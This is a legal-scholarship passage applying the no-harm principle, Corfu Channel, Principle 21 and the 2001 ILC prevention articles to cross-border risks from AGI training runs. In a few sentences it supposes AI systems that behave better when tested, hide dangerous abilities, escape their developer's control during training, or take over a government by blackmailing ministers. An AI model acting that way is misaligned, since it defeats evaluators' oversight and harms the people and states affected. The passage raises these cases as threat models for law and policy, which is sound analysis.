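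Miller wants to extend the Trail Smelter principle to COVID-19 and argues that it covers serious harm from regulatory failure in general. The tribunal's holding was about injury "by fumes". Miller omits those two words when quoting it, and Bratspies and Miller replace them with "[environmental]". Both versions may describe what the rule has become, but the arbitrators ruled only on fumes and limited their order to the conditions in one river valley at the time.

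The tribunal also said little about how much care a state must take. It asked whether the smelter had done damage, not whether Canada had regulated it reasonably well, and then told Canada to prevent more damage. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that Canada met the standard of due diligence by cooperating with the United States and accepting arbitration, but this is a modern interpretation of the facts, not a finding of the tribunal.

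### How AGI differs

The fumes came from one identifiable smelter, but an accident with AGI might involve a developer in one country, a data centre in another and a user in a third. Several companies are also working on similar systems. These differences would complicate a claim for damages, but they matter less for prevention, because a government can regulate every developer in its jurisdiction without knowing which of them would otherwise cause a disaster.

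Canada and the United States were also neighbours with similar industries. The tribunal noted that an American company might one day harm Canadians, so both governments had reason to want a moderate rule. John Read, a Canadian government lawyer at the time, later wrote that a ban on all cross-border damage would have put an end to Detroit and Buffalo as well as the smelter. Kenya cannot offer the United States a similar bargain. The United States still has its duty without that reciprocity, but it lacks one of the main reasons a government would submit to a tribunal.

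The arbitration required Canada's consent, but an exposed state could not count on the United States or China to consent to a case about AGI. As Miller notes, the United States did not take part when the International Court of Justice heard the merits of Nicaragua's case against it. According to *Of paradoxes, precedents, and progeny*, the United States has also become equivocal about the legal status of the principle on which it won at Trail.

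The timing of the harm matters even more, because nobody can produce measurements of damage from a catastrophe that has not happened. By 1938 the tribunal had years of crop statistics and gas readings, and the United States still recovered less than 4% of its claim. An exposed state would do better to rely on the precautionary reasoning of the 2025 climate opinion than on the 1941 standard of proof. The Trail standard is more useful for smaller harms that have already occurred, such as damage from an AI system that breaks into a foreign company's computers.

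Finally, money could compensate for a lost alfalfa crop and for much of the damage from a limited AI accident, but not for extinction.

### Whether the operating regime is a better model

The tribunal's control regime for the smelter is a useful precedent for the most serious AI risks because it applied before the damage was done. A similar regime for AI might let a developer continue a training run only while the model's test results stayed within agreed limits. Inspectors from exposed states could see those results, and a panel of engineers could change the limits as they learned more. The regime's zero limit, which required the smelter to stop emissions from its roasting plants in dangerous conditions and let it start again when they passed, is especially useful as a precedent because a temporary stop is easier for a host government to accept than a permanent ban.

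This regime would be very hard to copy for AI. Dean and Swain could measure how much gas reached a farm, and scientists had tested how much of it plants could tolerate. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI system is to causing a catastrophe. The gas also behaved the same way whether or not a recorder was running, whereas an AI system might behave better when it is being tested. Finally, the two scientists could make mistakes without causing a catastrophe. If they set a limit too high in 1939, some farmers would lose part of a crop, and the tribunal could lower the limit the next year.

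Arbitration is also slow. Fifteen years passed between Stroh's complaint and the final award, while AI developers now replace their best models within months. An AI regime would need interim limits from the start, like those the tribunal imposed for the summer of 1938 while scientists were still setting up their instruments.

The two kinds of fumigation suggest how strict those limits should be. If dangerous abilities appeared gradually, monitoring might be enough, as it often was in winter, because regulators would have time to react. If they could appear suddenly, or if a system could hide them, the summer mornings would be the better comparison, and a developer would have to stop well before monitoring detected a problem. Damages would still have a place in either case, since the tribunal kept them for harm that its rules failed to prevent. They would also give a host state a financial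 reason to enforce the limits, except where an accident would leave nobody to pay or nobody to compensate.

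## Stockholm Principle 21 and how it became binding law

Eight years after the final award in the Trail Smelter arbitration, the International Court of Justice ruled in the Corfu Channel case on a country's failure to warn ships about mines in its waters. Lawyers now cite the case alongside Trail Smelter as a source of the no-harm principle, although it did not involve pollution.

### The mined strait

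On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed north from the Greek island of Corfu through the strait that separates it from Albania. The British navy had cleared the channel of mines in 1944, checked it again in 1945 and thought it safe. HMS Saumarez struck a mine in Albanian waters, and HMS Volage struck another while towing her back. The British government counted 44 dead and 42 injured, though the International Court of Justice's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), gives 45 dead. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 recently laid mines in the same place.

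The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) considers three British theories about who was responsible for mines in the Corfu Channel. The first was that Albania had laid them itself, but it had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. The second was that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's help. The Court found a witness's account of mines being loaded onto ships at a Yugoslav port too weak for so grave a charge. It accepted the third theory, that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

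The Court refused to presume knowledge just because Albania controlled the waters. It said a state in this position may have to explain what happened and cannot simply plead ignorance. Because a victim can seldom collect direct proof on another state's territory, the Court accepted circumstantial evidence, provided it left no reasonable doubt.

Plenty of indirect evidence suggested that Albania knew about the minelaying. Albania watched the strait closely, and its gunners had fired towards two British cruisers that May. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore. When naval experts sent an unlit boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, observers could see and hear it. Albania had also protested about the British minesweeping without complaining that anyone had mined its waters. The Court held Albania responsible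 by 11 votes to 5. A journal comment, *Corfu Channel Case*, highlights a line from the dissent of the Soviet judge, Krylov: "One cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities."

Albanian lookouts had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned the ships. The duty to warn rested partly on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

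This reasoning would help an exposed state prove what a host government knew about a frontier model. Direct proof would rarely be available, because most test results stay with the developer and sometimes its government. The state could instead show that government evaluators had tested the model, or that the developer had sent them its safety reports. But Albania knew about mines already in the water, whereas a host government may know only that experts disagree about the danger of AGI. The Court did not have to decide whether that kind of knowledge is enough. The case more firmly supports a narrower duty for a government to warn the countries at risk when it learns that an AI system on its territory is attacking computers abroad.

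The United Kingdom also lost part of the case. It had swept the strait for mines in November against Albania's wishes, partly to secure them as evidence, and the judges held unanimously that this violated Albanian sovereignty. An exposed state that broke into an AI company's servers to see what the company was building might face a similar claim.

### The bargain of 1972

The duty got its modern environmental wording at a conference in Stockholm in June 1972. Principle 21 of the United Nations' *Stockholm Declaration* (1972) recognises that states have the "sovereign right to exploit their own resources pursuant to their own environmental policies". It also makes them responsible for ensuring that "activities within their jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment in other states or in areas outside any state's jurisdiction.

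The pairing reflects a bargain. Western industrial countries had circulated early drafts centred on ecology, and developing countries feared that environmental rules would hold back their growth. Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment (Stockholm Declaration)*, recounts how developing countries got development back into the text, including in Principle 8, which calls economic and social development essential. Under Principle 21, every government kept control of its own forests, mines and rivers and accepted responsibility for any damage that using them might do elsewhere.

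The negotiators left out an important duty, to tell other states in advance about projects that might harm them. A draft principle on "prior information" covered this, but Brazil objected, and the working group dropped the draft and referred the matter to the UN General Assembly. Later that year, the Assembly affirmed a duty to inform, but only by implication.

In a dispute over AGI, rich and poor countries would partly swap positions, with the United States stressing sovereignty and Kenya stressing responsibility. The wording of the sovereignty half would not help the United States much, because a trained model is not a natural resource. The United States would have to rely on its general right to run its own economy. Some exposed states would want both halves, because they hope to build their own AI industries.

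### What changed at Rio

Twenty years later, the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) reaffirmed the Stockholm text and sought to build on it. Rio Principle 2 repeats Principle 21 but adds the words "and developmental", so that states may exploit their resources under their own "environmental and developmental policies". The Group of 77, the UN's bloc of developing countries, had already rejected a longer "Earth Charter" because they thought it put the environment ahead of development. The part on states' responsibility stayed the same, so the new words probably changed the political balance more than the legal duty.

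Other Rio principles made a bigger difference. Principle 17 calls for environmental impact assessment, Principle 18 for warnings in an emergency, and Principle 19 for advance notice and consultation. These filled the gap that Brazil's objection had left, and Handl now considers all three customary law. Principle 15 added a precautionary approach, which the Stockholm text lacks.

### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

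Neither declaration is a treaty. Delegates at Stockholm adopted the Stockholm declaration by acclamation, and the General Assembly welcomed it by 112 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. But the Soviet Union and its allies had boycotted the conference, and some governments that attended still doubted that the responsibility half of Principle 21 was already customary law.

The International Court of Justice removed that doubt in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits either. Some states argued that any use would breach Principle 21 and Rio Principle 2, because the damage would cross borders. Others answered that these principles did not bind anyone, or that environmental rules were mainly for peacetime. The Court held that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their "jurisdiction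 and control" respect the environment of other countries and of places that no state controls. It said this obligation is "now part of the corpus of international law relating to the environment".

The judges said so in one sentence and cited no survey of state practice or opinio juris. This matters little for pollution, because the Court has repeated the finding several times and hardly anyone disputes it. But the opinion also gives no reasoning from which to work out how far the rule extends, which matters more for AGI.

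The duty did not decide the case either. The Court found that environmental law does not specifically prohibit nuclear weapons or take away a state's right of self-defence, though a state must consider environmental damage when it judges whether force is necessary and proportionate. A host government might make a similar argument by calling AGI vital to its defence. The comparison is weak because the Court was discussing armed conflict, not a company training a model in peacetime.

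The opinion is also a useful guide for governments that want to create new law on AGI. To decide whether General Assembly resolutions were evidence of opinio juris, the International Court of Justice looked at their content and at how states had adopted them. The Assembly had passed a long series of resolutions calling nuclear weapons illegal, but several had drawn many negative votes and abstentions, and some states still relied on nuclear deterrence, so the judges found no customary ban. A resolution against AGI development would probably also fail to establish a customary ban if the United States and China voted against it. A general statement of responsibility that both could accept, as most states accepted Principle 21, might achieve more in the long run.

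### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

The Court applied the duty to privately run factories in 2010. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina. The company Botnia had been running one of them, the Orion mill, since November 2007. The mill was among the largest in the world, according to *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010). A 1975 treaty required each country to inform a joint river commission of such plans, then notify the other country and negotiate. Argentina alleged that Uruguay had skipped these steps and that the Orion mill was polluting the river.

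According to its press release on *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties, because it issued the first permits without informing the commission and authorised construction before the negotiations were over. The judges found by 11 votes to 3 that Uruguay had not breached its substantive duties, because Argentina had no conclusive evidence that the mill had harmed the river or that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence. Argentina had asked for the mill's demolition and for compensation, but received only a declaration that Uruguay had broken the treaty.

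The Court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment for a planned activity that may cause significant harm across a border. Each state decides what its assessment must contain, so a host government would have a good deal of freedom in how it tests an AI model.

In *Pulp Mills (Judgment)*, the International Court of Justice reasoned that negotiations would be pointless if Uruguay could build the mills in the meantime. Uruguay could therefore neither build nor authorise them during the negotiating period, but that bar ended once 180 days had passed without agreement. A similar rule for frontier training runs would give exposed states several months to raise objections, but no veto. The rule in *Pulp Mills* came from the 1975 treaty, however, and there is no such treaty for AI.

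### Dredging and a road beside the San Juan River

In 2015 the Court decided two joined disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, which share a border along the San Juan River. Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua was dredging the river without the necessary assessment and consultation. Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica had built a road along the bank without assessing its effects.

Brunnée's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* sets out the sequence the Court followed. A state must first find out whether its project risks significant harm across the border. If it does, the state must carry out an impact assessment, and if the assessment confirms the risk, the state may have to notify its neighbour and consult in good faith. Nicaragua's dredging carried no such risk, so Nicaragua did not have to do more. Costa Rica's road did, and Costa Rica had broken the law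 by building it without an assessment. But Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm, so the Court found that Costa Rica had not breached the duty to prevent such harm.

Two judges criticized this approach. Judge Donoghue wrote that a state can be responsible for carelessness at the planning stage even if no damage follows. Judge Dugard called it backward-looking and worried that a state could escape responsibility by pointing out afterwards that nothing had gone wrong.

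On Donoghue's view, an exposed state could complain about careless regulation of AGI before any catastrophe, and the 2025 climate opinion makes that view easier to defend. Even under the 2015 judgment, failing to assess a risky project is itself a breach, which a claimant can prove without proving damage.

### How well the rule fits AGI

The duty covers private companies. In Pulp Mills, the Court said that due diligence includes vigilance in enforcing the rules against "public and private operators". The phrase "jurisdiction or control" in Principle 21 is wider than "territory" in the Trail Smelter award, so it could cover an American company that trained a model on a ship or in orbit. A host state might point out that the 1996 opinion uses "jurisdiction and control" instead, and disclaim activities over which it has only one of the two.

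Principle 21 also protects areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. Brunnée and Schrijver (2023), in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, find little concrete state practice on this part of the rule and treat as open the question of who may invoke it. Gervasi and Duvic Paoli, in *Harm to the Global Commons on Trial*, argue that prevention protects the environment as an interest of the whole community and is not only a matter between two states. Exposed states would need that argument if an AI project threatened only the oceans, but not in a global catastrophe, which would harm each of them on its own territory.

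Because the duty requires diligence and not success, judges would have to decide what proper care means for AGI, and they would struggle. In Pulp Mills, the judges could compare the mill's discharges with limits that the river commission had set, and ask whether the mill used the best available technology. No international body has set comparable limits for frontier models.

The word "environment" is the hardest to apply to AGI risk. Harm from an engineered virus that an AI system helped to release could count as environmental damage, especially as the International Court of Justice (1996) described the environment as "the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings". Brunnée and Schrijver likewise include all forms of life in their working definition, though they note that international law has left the term largely undefined. It would be a stretch to apply the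 term to a banking collapse or an AI system that seized control of a government.

For those harms, the Corfu Channel rule fits better because it protects the rights of states in general, but it depends on what the host government knew. The text of Principle 21 has no knowledge requirement, but it covers only the environment. McIntyre (2020), in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*, points out that the Court linked the two in Pulp Mills, where it traced the customary rule of prevention to the diligence a state owes in its territory and quoted Corfu Channel in support. This is a reasonable basis for arguing that one broad duty lies behind both rules, but the Court was deciding a case about river pollution and did not need to go that far.

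### A duty that courts affirm and seldom enforce

This is arguably a poor record. In both river cases, the Court endorsed the duty to prevent harm but found no substantive breach of it. In 2018, it did award compensation for lost ecosystem services in the San Juan River dispute, but that was for damage Nicaragua had done on Costa Rican territory. McIntyre notes that findings of state responsibility are rare even for shared rivers, where the damage is often obvious and its source easy to identify. Harm from AGI would be less obvious and harder to trace.

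Brunnée sees more promise in the procedural duties. It is easier to show that a government carried out no assessment than to show that its factory poisoned a river, and such a finding can push the government to take better precautions. In Brunnée's example, a state threatened by rising seas can ask what steps another country took, without having to prove that that country's emissions caused a particular rise. A state exposed to AGI risk could likewise ask a host government whether anyone assessed the training run, what they found, and whom they told.

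Court records also omit projects that governments quietly changed or dropped after a neighbour objected, though such cases are hard to verify. States in water disputes have often turned to negotiated settlements and treaty bodies because the no-harm rule was so vague, but in McIntyre's judgment these have had very limited success.

Procedural duties are most useful when the information arrives early enough to change a decision. Uruguay did not follow the procedure, yet it kept its mill and paid nothing. Argentina could accept that because nobody had proved that the mill did any harm. A declaration of breach would be worth much less after an AI catastrophe, so exposed states would need the assessment and consultation before training began. That is also when the host government would have the strongest commercial reasons to avoid them.

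## The 2001 articles on prevention, applied to a frontier training run

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) contain the most detailed rules on what a state must do before a dangerous project begins. The 19 articles, each with a commentary, apply to activities that international law does not prohibit, so Kenya could invoke them without showing that AGI development is illegal. They give an exposed state the right to be consulted about a project but not to veto it.

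### A text that never became a treaty

The Commission took up the subject in 1978 because its work on state responsibility covered only wrongful acts, and so did not help a state harmed by a neighbour's lawful and careful activity. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, describes a long disagreement over what should follow if a state neglects its duty of prevention. Robert Quentin-Baxter, who first led the work, proposed that other states should have no right of action. His successor, Julio Barboza, would have allowed them redress only if harm occurred. In its final commentary, the Commission said that such neglect does not make the activity itself illegal but can engage the state's responsibility. A state exposed to AGI risk would rely heavily on this last point, because it would want to complain before a catastrophe.

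The International Law Commission drafted the Articles as a framework convention, but its web page on the topic, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no treaty based on them. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly annexed the Articles to a resolution and later asked for a compilation of the court decisions that refer to them. The Commission dealt with compensation separately, in principles it adopted in 2006.

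The Articles therefore bind states only where they reflect custom. Pemmaraju thinks courts have confirmed the main parts: due diligence, prior authorisation based on a risk assessment, and a duty to inform, consult and negotiate in good faith. He led the Commission's work on the final text, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the river cases of 2010 and 2015 broadly support him, as does a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. His list does not include finer details such as fixed waiting periods, which a host state could fairly call recommendations.

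### A low probability of disaster

Article 2 defines the risks that trigger the duties to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The International Law Commission had in mind what it called ultrahazardous activities, whose dangers rarely materialise but could be grave if they did. This definition suits AGI much better than the Trail Smelter standard, which required clear and convincing evidence of injury.

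Risk under the Articles depends on the combined effect of probability and magnitude. A chemical works with a 50% chance of killing ten people across the border would mean five expected deaths. A training run in the United States with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction would mean about 7,950 expected deaths in other countries. That probability is a thousand times lower than the 0.1% used earlier as an illustration. A government could therefore think that fears about AGI are wildly exaggerated and still have duties under the Articles.

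The Commission gave no formula, however, and did not specify a minimum probability. It excluded a very low probability of merely significant harm, because otherwise the duties would apply to virtually any activity, but left open whether a very low probability of disaster is excluded too. A host state could also argue that the risk from AGI is unknown, not low, and that the definition presupposes a danger that can be estimated.

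In its commentaries, the Commission judged risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, even if the people running the activity underestimated it. States must also take steps to identify dangerous activities, and the precautionary principle suggests they may have to act before the science is certain. A host government that had investigated AGI thoroughly and found little risk would have a respectable defence.

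An activity can also become risky after it starts. The Commission's example is a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. By the same reasoning, a model already in use would come under the Articles if researchers discovered a dangerous capability that nobody had tested for, provided the harm was of a kind the Articles cover.

### Whether the harm is physical

Article 1 covers only activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policy, such as an interest rate rise that ruins a neighbour's exporters. It therefore required the activity to have a physical quality and the harm to result from that quality.

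Its example was a stockpile of weapons. A stockpile does not in itself lead to war, because somebody has to decide to use the weapons, but storing explosives carries an inherent risk that they will blow up by accident. This suggests a similar distinction for AI between misuse, where a person decides to do harm with a model, and accidents, where a model does harm that nobody intended. The Articles fit accidents better.

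In a draft of the commentaries dated 1 June, the International Law Commission (2001) went further and required the consequence to arise "in response to a natural law" and not from "an intervening policy decision". The final commentary omits both phrases. An exposed state could cite the omission as evidence that the Commission did not want so strict a test, but the evidence is weak because the final commentary kept the weapons example, which makes much the same point.

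A pandemic fits the Articles more easily than the other feared catastrophes do, because illness and death are harm to persons and a virus physically crosses borders, as smoke does. If a model running laboratory equipment made and released a virus that nobody had asked for, the exposed state could compare the release to an explosion at an arms depot. If a terrorist followed the model's instructions, the host state could reply that the terrorist's decision caused the harm. In both cases, the host state could also object that explosives are dangerous because of their chemistry, whereas a model is dangerous because of the problems it can solve. This objection has some force for a model that only answers questions, but less for one that controls machines.

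It is harder to say whether the articles cover a power-grid failure. Suppose an AI system in a Virginia data centre shut down Kenya's grid. Transformers would burn out and hospital patients would die, so the harm would be physical, but only signals would have crossed the border. On a narrow reading, something like fumes or water must cross, since the Commission wrote of "transboundary physical consequences which, in turn, result in significant harm". On a wider reading, signals are physical too, and the Commission never required a particular medium. The wider reading seems better where equipment breaks, because a wrecked grid is nothing like the economic policies that the Commission meant to exclude. It is less convincing if the attack only scrambles bank records. Pemmaraju takes the middle position that some of the duties might extend to cyberattacks, but that risks unrelated to physical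 consequences need treatment on a different basis.

The Articles probably do not cover a loss of political control. Suppose an AI system came to dominate Kenya's government without violence, by blackmailing ministers or by taking over so much official work that nobody could overrule it. Article 2 defines harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, and self-government is not obviously any of these. The damage would also be hard to measure by the "factual and objective standards" the Commission required. Kenya would still have to point to a physical consequence, even though the Commission excluded only the effects of state policies and a private company's training run is not a state policy.

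These gaps may matter less than they seem to, because one training run could carry all three risks. If the risk of a pandemic brings the run within Article 1, the host state has to require authorisation for it, assess it and notify other states, whatever other risks it carries. Kenya should therefore base its request on a pandemic or a grid failure, even if it worries more about losing control of its government. Article 18 also preserves a state's other duties under treaties and customary law, so a host state could not treat a gap in the Articles as permission.

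### What the host state must do first

Under Article 3, the state of origin must do whatever is appropriate to prevent significant harm to other countries or, failing that, to minimize the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, which the International Law Commission described as the care expected of a good government.

The Commission drew on the Alabama arbitration of 1872, in which the United States complained that Britain had let private shipyards build warships for the Confederacy. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States argued for diligence proportionate to the seriousness of the matter and the strength of the state concerned. The tribunal leaned towards the American view and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend inadequate laws. This would weaken the United States' position in a dispute over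 AGI, because it could not defend itself by saying that American law gave regulators no power over training runs.

States have occasionally accepted the same point about private industry. After a chemical accident at the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical companies with due diligence.

Article 6 requires the state to authorise any activity within the scope of the Articles, and any major change to it, in advance. The Commission's examples of major changes include adding production capacity and introducing new technology on a large scale, so a training run ten times the size of the last one would probably count. A host state would need some kind of licensing, but could choose the form. If the company broke the terms, the state would have to act, and withdraw the licence if necessary.

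Article 7 requires the state to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other countries. The company may carry out the assessment itself, as is normal in other industries, but the Commission presumed that the state would appoint an authority to check it and would accept responsibility for its conclusions. National law determines most of what the assessment must contain. A developer's safety report would therefore be a reasonable starting point, unless it considered only the company's customers or only harm within the country.

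Which government must do this depends mainly on where the computers are. If an American company trained its model in Malaysia, Malaysia would be the state of origin, because the Commission gave priority to territory when jurisdictions compete. The United States might also have duties, since the Commission expected states that share jurisdiction over an activity to comply individually and, where appropriate, jointly. Malaysia might object that it could not know what the company was doing. Developing countries made a similar point during the drafting, when they resisted a proposal to presume that a state knows the risks of whatever happens on its territory. They had in mind the Bhopal disaster, in which gas escaped from an Indian plant that an American multinational controlled.

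### Kenya asks to be notified

Suppose an American company wants to begin an unusually large training run in September. It applies for authorisation in January, and by 1 February the government has assessed the run and found a small risk of a catastrophe abroad.

Article 8 would then require the United States to notify Kenya and send it the technical information behind the assessment, both the raw data and the analysis. The United States could not decide on the application until Kenya replied or the response period ended. The Articles allow up to six months for a response, so the period would end on 1 August at the latest. Kenya would have to inform the people likely to be affected before it responded. Nearly every other country would be entitled to the same notice, so the United States might do better to send the information through an international organisation, as the Commission suggested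 for cases that affect many states.

Either government could then ask for consultations under Article 9. They would agree on a timetable and look for measures acceptable to both, such as outside testing, stricter isolation of the model, or a pause halfway through training to examine it. Both would have to negotiate in good faith. If they failed to agree, the United States could authorise the run anyway, though it would still have to take Kenya's interests into account.

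More likely, nobody would notify Kenya. Suppose Kenya learns of the plan from a newspaper in March. Article 11 lets it ask the United States to apply Article 8, provided it has reasonable grounds and documents them. The Commission wanted more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension", so a general statement that AI is dangerous would not be enough. Kenya could submit test results from the company's earlier models, records of accidents, and an explanation of how the new run might make those problems worse.

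The United States would have to reconsider and, if it still saw no duty to notify, give documented reasons within a reasonable time. If Kenya were not satisfied, the two would have to begin consultations promptly. During the consultations, Kenya could ask the United States to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This is the closest the Articles come to letting an exposed state stop a training run, even temporarily.

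The duties continue after the run begins. Article 12 requires both states to share information that could help prevent harm, and Article 17 requires the United States to warn Kenya immediately of an emergency. If the two disagreed about the facts and could not agree within six months on how to resolve the dispute, either could demand a fact-finding commission under Article 19. The United States could not block it by refusing to nominate a member, because Kenya could then ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a single investigator. But this procedure appears only in the Articles, so without a treaty the United States could decline to take part, and the run would probably be over before Kenya could demand a commission.

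A paragraph in the International Law Commission's June 2001 draft placed a greater burden on the state of origin to prove that it had complied, which would have helped Kenya. The final version omits that paragraph, so Kenya might have to prove carelessness from records that the company and the American government hold.

### Information a host state may withhold

Article 14 allows the state of origin to withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The International Law Commission called this a narrow exception. But the word "vital" applies only to the first two categories, and almost everything about how a company trains a model could be said to concern intellectual property. National law also normally decides what counts as an industrial secret, so the state of origin has considerable control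 over the exception's scope.

Some of this secrecy would be justified. A test that shows how a model could help someone make a virus is itself dangerous, and sending it to nearly 200 governments would be reckless. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would also be valuable to thieves and rival states.

The exception applies only to the duties to provide information, so the United States would still have to assess the run, consult Kenya and take precautions. It would also have to provide as much information as it could, including a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. For example, it could report that the model had failed a test of biological capabilities without revealing the questions. Kenya would have difficulty checking whether such a summary was accurate, and the Articles rely on good faith for that. Inspection by a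 trusted third party would be a sensible solution, but no article requires it.

Article 13 adds a duty to inform the people who might be affected, at home and abroad, and to find out their views. The Commission accepted that confidentiality may limit how much they can take part, but Kenyans would still have some opportunity to comment on a risk to their own lives, which few people outside the host countries have now. How much this would achieve depends on whether people with the power to change the plan considered the comments.

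### The balance of interests

Article 10 lists factors for the two governments to weigh during consultations. The list is not exhaustive, and no factor has priority. Because the governments weigh these factors only after Kenya has been heard, the other government could not use them to justify refusing to notify Kenya, though it could easily use them to reject a demand for a long suspension.

The factors most favourable to Kenya are the degree of risk and the possibility of repairing the harm, because nobody can repair an extinction. The United States could point to the importance of the activity, meaning its social, economic and technical advantages. The only advantages Article 10 mentions are those to the state of origin, but other relevant factors count too, so the balance would also include new medicines for Kenya and the deaths that a delay might cause.

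The cost of prevention would favour the United States. The Commission said prevention should not be so expensive that it makes the activity economically unviable, so a six-month round of tests would be easier to defend than a ban. But the governments must also consider whether the company could achieve similar results by a safer method. If several specialised models could provide most of the medical benefits, the case for one very general and less predictable model would be weaker.

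Kenya could also offer to share the cost. The Commission thought that a contribution from the exposed state might make it reasonable to expect more expensive precautions, though the operator or the state of origin should pay for the basic ones. Kenya could contribute very little compared with the price of a frontier training run, but a large group of exposed states might be able to fund independent testing.

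The last factor is the standards the exposed state applies to comparable activities. An American negotiator might ask why Kenya demands tests it does not require of its own companies. Kenya could reply that none of its companies does anything comparable, and cite the strictest rules in other countries instead.

### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Lawyers are having a similar argument about solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space. In the best-known method, aircraft would spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere. A single country might be able to do this alone. The possible side effects include changes to the monsoon, and temperatures would rise quickly if the spraying stopped suddenly. Nobody has deployed the technology, so the question is whether the duty of prevention restricts a state before any harm occurs.

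*Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination* (Sulyok 2025) distinguishes three views of the duty to prevent harm. The strictest bars states from deploying a technology unless they can rule out harm to other countries. A middle view lets them go ahead if they follow safeguards such as assessment and transparency. The weakest lets them develop the technology freely as long as they take care to limit its side effects. Sulyok rejects the weakest view because it would leave the duty with almost no preventive role, and thinks there are strong arguments for the strictest.

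Sulyok acknowledges that no court has yet found a breach of the forward-looking duty where no material harm occurred. In the Costa Rican road case of 2015, the Court found that Costa Rica had breached only its duty to assess. An exposed state can therefore be fairly confident that a host state must assess a dangerous training run in advance, but much less confident that a court would order the run to stop.

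The middle view is also the closest to the 2001 Articles, which regulate dangerous activities and leave the final decision to the state of origin. The strictest view would be harder to defend for AGI than for geoengineering. One of Sulyok's arguments comes from the Bosnian genocide case, where the Court reasoned that a state cannot satisfy a duty to prevent something in which it actively takes part. The argument is strongest if deployment would certainly harm someone, as some scientists expect of geoengineering, whereas a training run might harm nobody. Geoengineering also avoids the dispute over Article 1, because particles in the atmosphere are plainly physical.

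It is also unsettled whether research on geoengineering requires as much care as deployment. That distinction may be less useful for AGI, because an AI system could conceivably escape its developer's control during training, before anyone decided to release it. If so, a host state that regulated only finished products would act too late.

Exposed states have already had some success in disputes over geoengineering. In February 2024, Switzerland withdrew a proposal at the UN Environment Assembly for further work on the subject after African countries objected. They did not need a court ruling, but a UN proposal is easier to stop than a project on which companies have already spent billions.

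Sulyok also considers whether states could escape the duty through a treaty permitting geoengineering. They could waive it among themselves, but not for a state outside the treaty. If the same reasoning applies to AGI, the United States and China could sign an agreement allowing each to build it, and Kenya would keep whatever rights it had before. The two governments would also struggle to change the customary rule through their own practice, because a new rule needs general support, including from the states whose interests it specially affects. Following Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the Nuclear Weapons case, Sulyok argues that these include the states that would suffer the harm as well as those that have the technology.

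## French nuclear tests in the Pacific

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests, although neither could name anyone whom the tests had made ill. Their lawyers therefore argued that a state has the right to decide for itself which risks its people will bear. This argument does not depend on injury, so it would suit a state exposed to AGI risk, but the Court never ruled on it.

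### The tests and the fallout

France exploded nuclear devices in the air over French Polynesia every year from 1966 to 1972 except 1969. The main site was Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. According to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France)* (1974), the atoll was 2,500 nautical miles from New Zealand's North Island and about 1,050 from the Cook Islands, a self-governing state linked to New Zealand. France declared danger zones in each test season to keep ships and aircraft away.

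The fallout travelled far beyond those zones. A UN scientific committee had recorded that atmospheric testing spread measurable amounts of radioactive matter around the world. Australia said that French fallout had reached its territory, was detectable in food and in people, and had added to the radiation Australians received. France called the amounts infinitesimal. It could cite Australia's own National Radiation Advisory Committee, which concluded in its reports from 1967 to 1972 that the fallout did not endanger Australians' health. New Zealand's National Radiation Laboratory had reached a similar conclusion about New Zealanders.

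Nobody could identify a victim of the fallout. As a hypothetical example, if it gave each of Australia's 13 million people an extra one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal cancer, the expected toll would be 1.3 deaths. No doctor could distinguish a cancer caused by the fallout from all the others in the country.

### The harm and the lack of consent

The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France), Interim Protection* (1973) records Australia's claims that any fallout on its territory was potentially dangerous and that any injury from it would be irreparable. To win on that ground, Australia would have needed evidence about doses and disease.

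Australia also argued that France violated its sovereignty by depositing fallout without its consent, and impaired its "independent right to determine what acts shall take place within its territory", including whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. On this view the size of the dose hardly matters. France could not have defended itself with the advisory committee's reports, just as a surgeon who operates on a patient without permission cannot defend the operation by showing that it did no harm.

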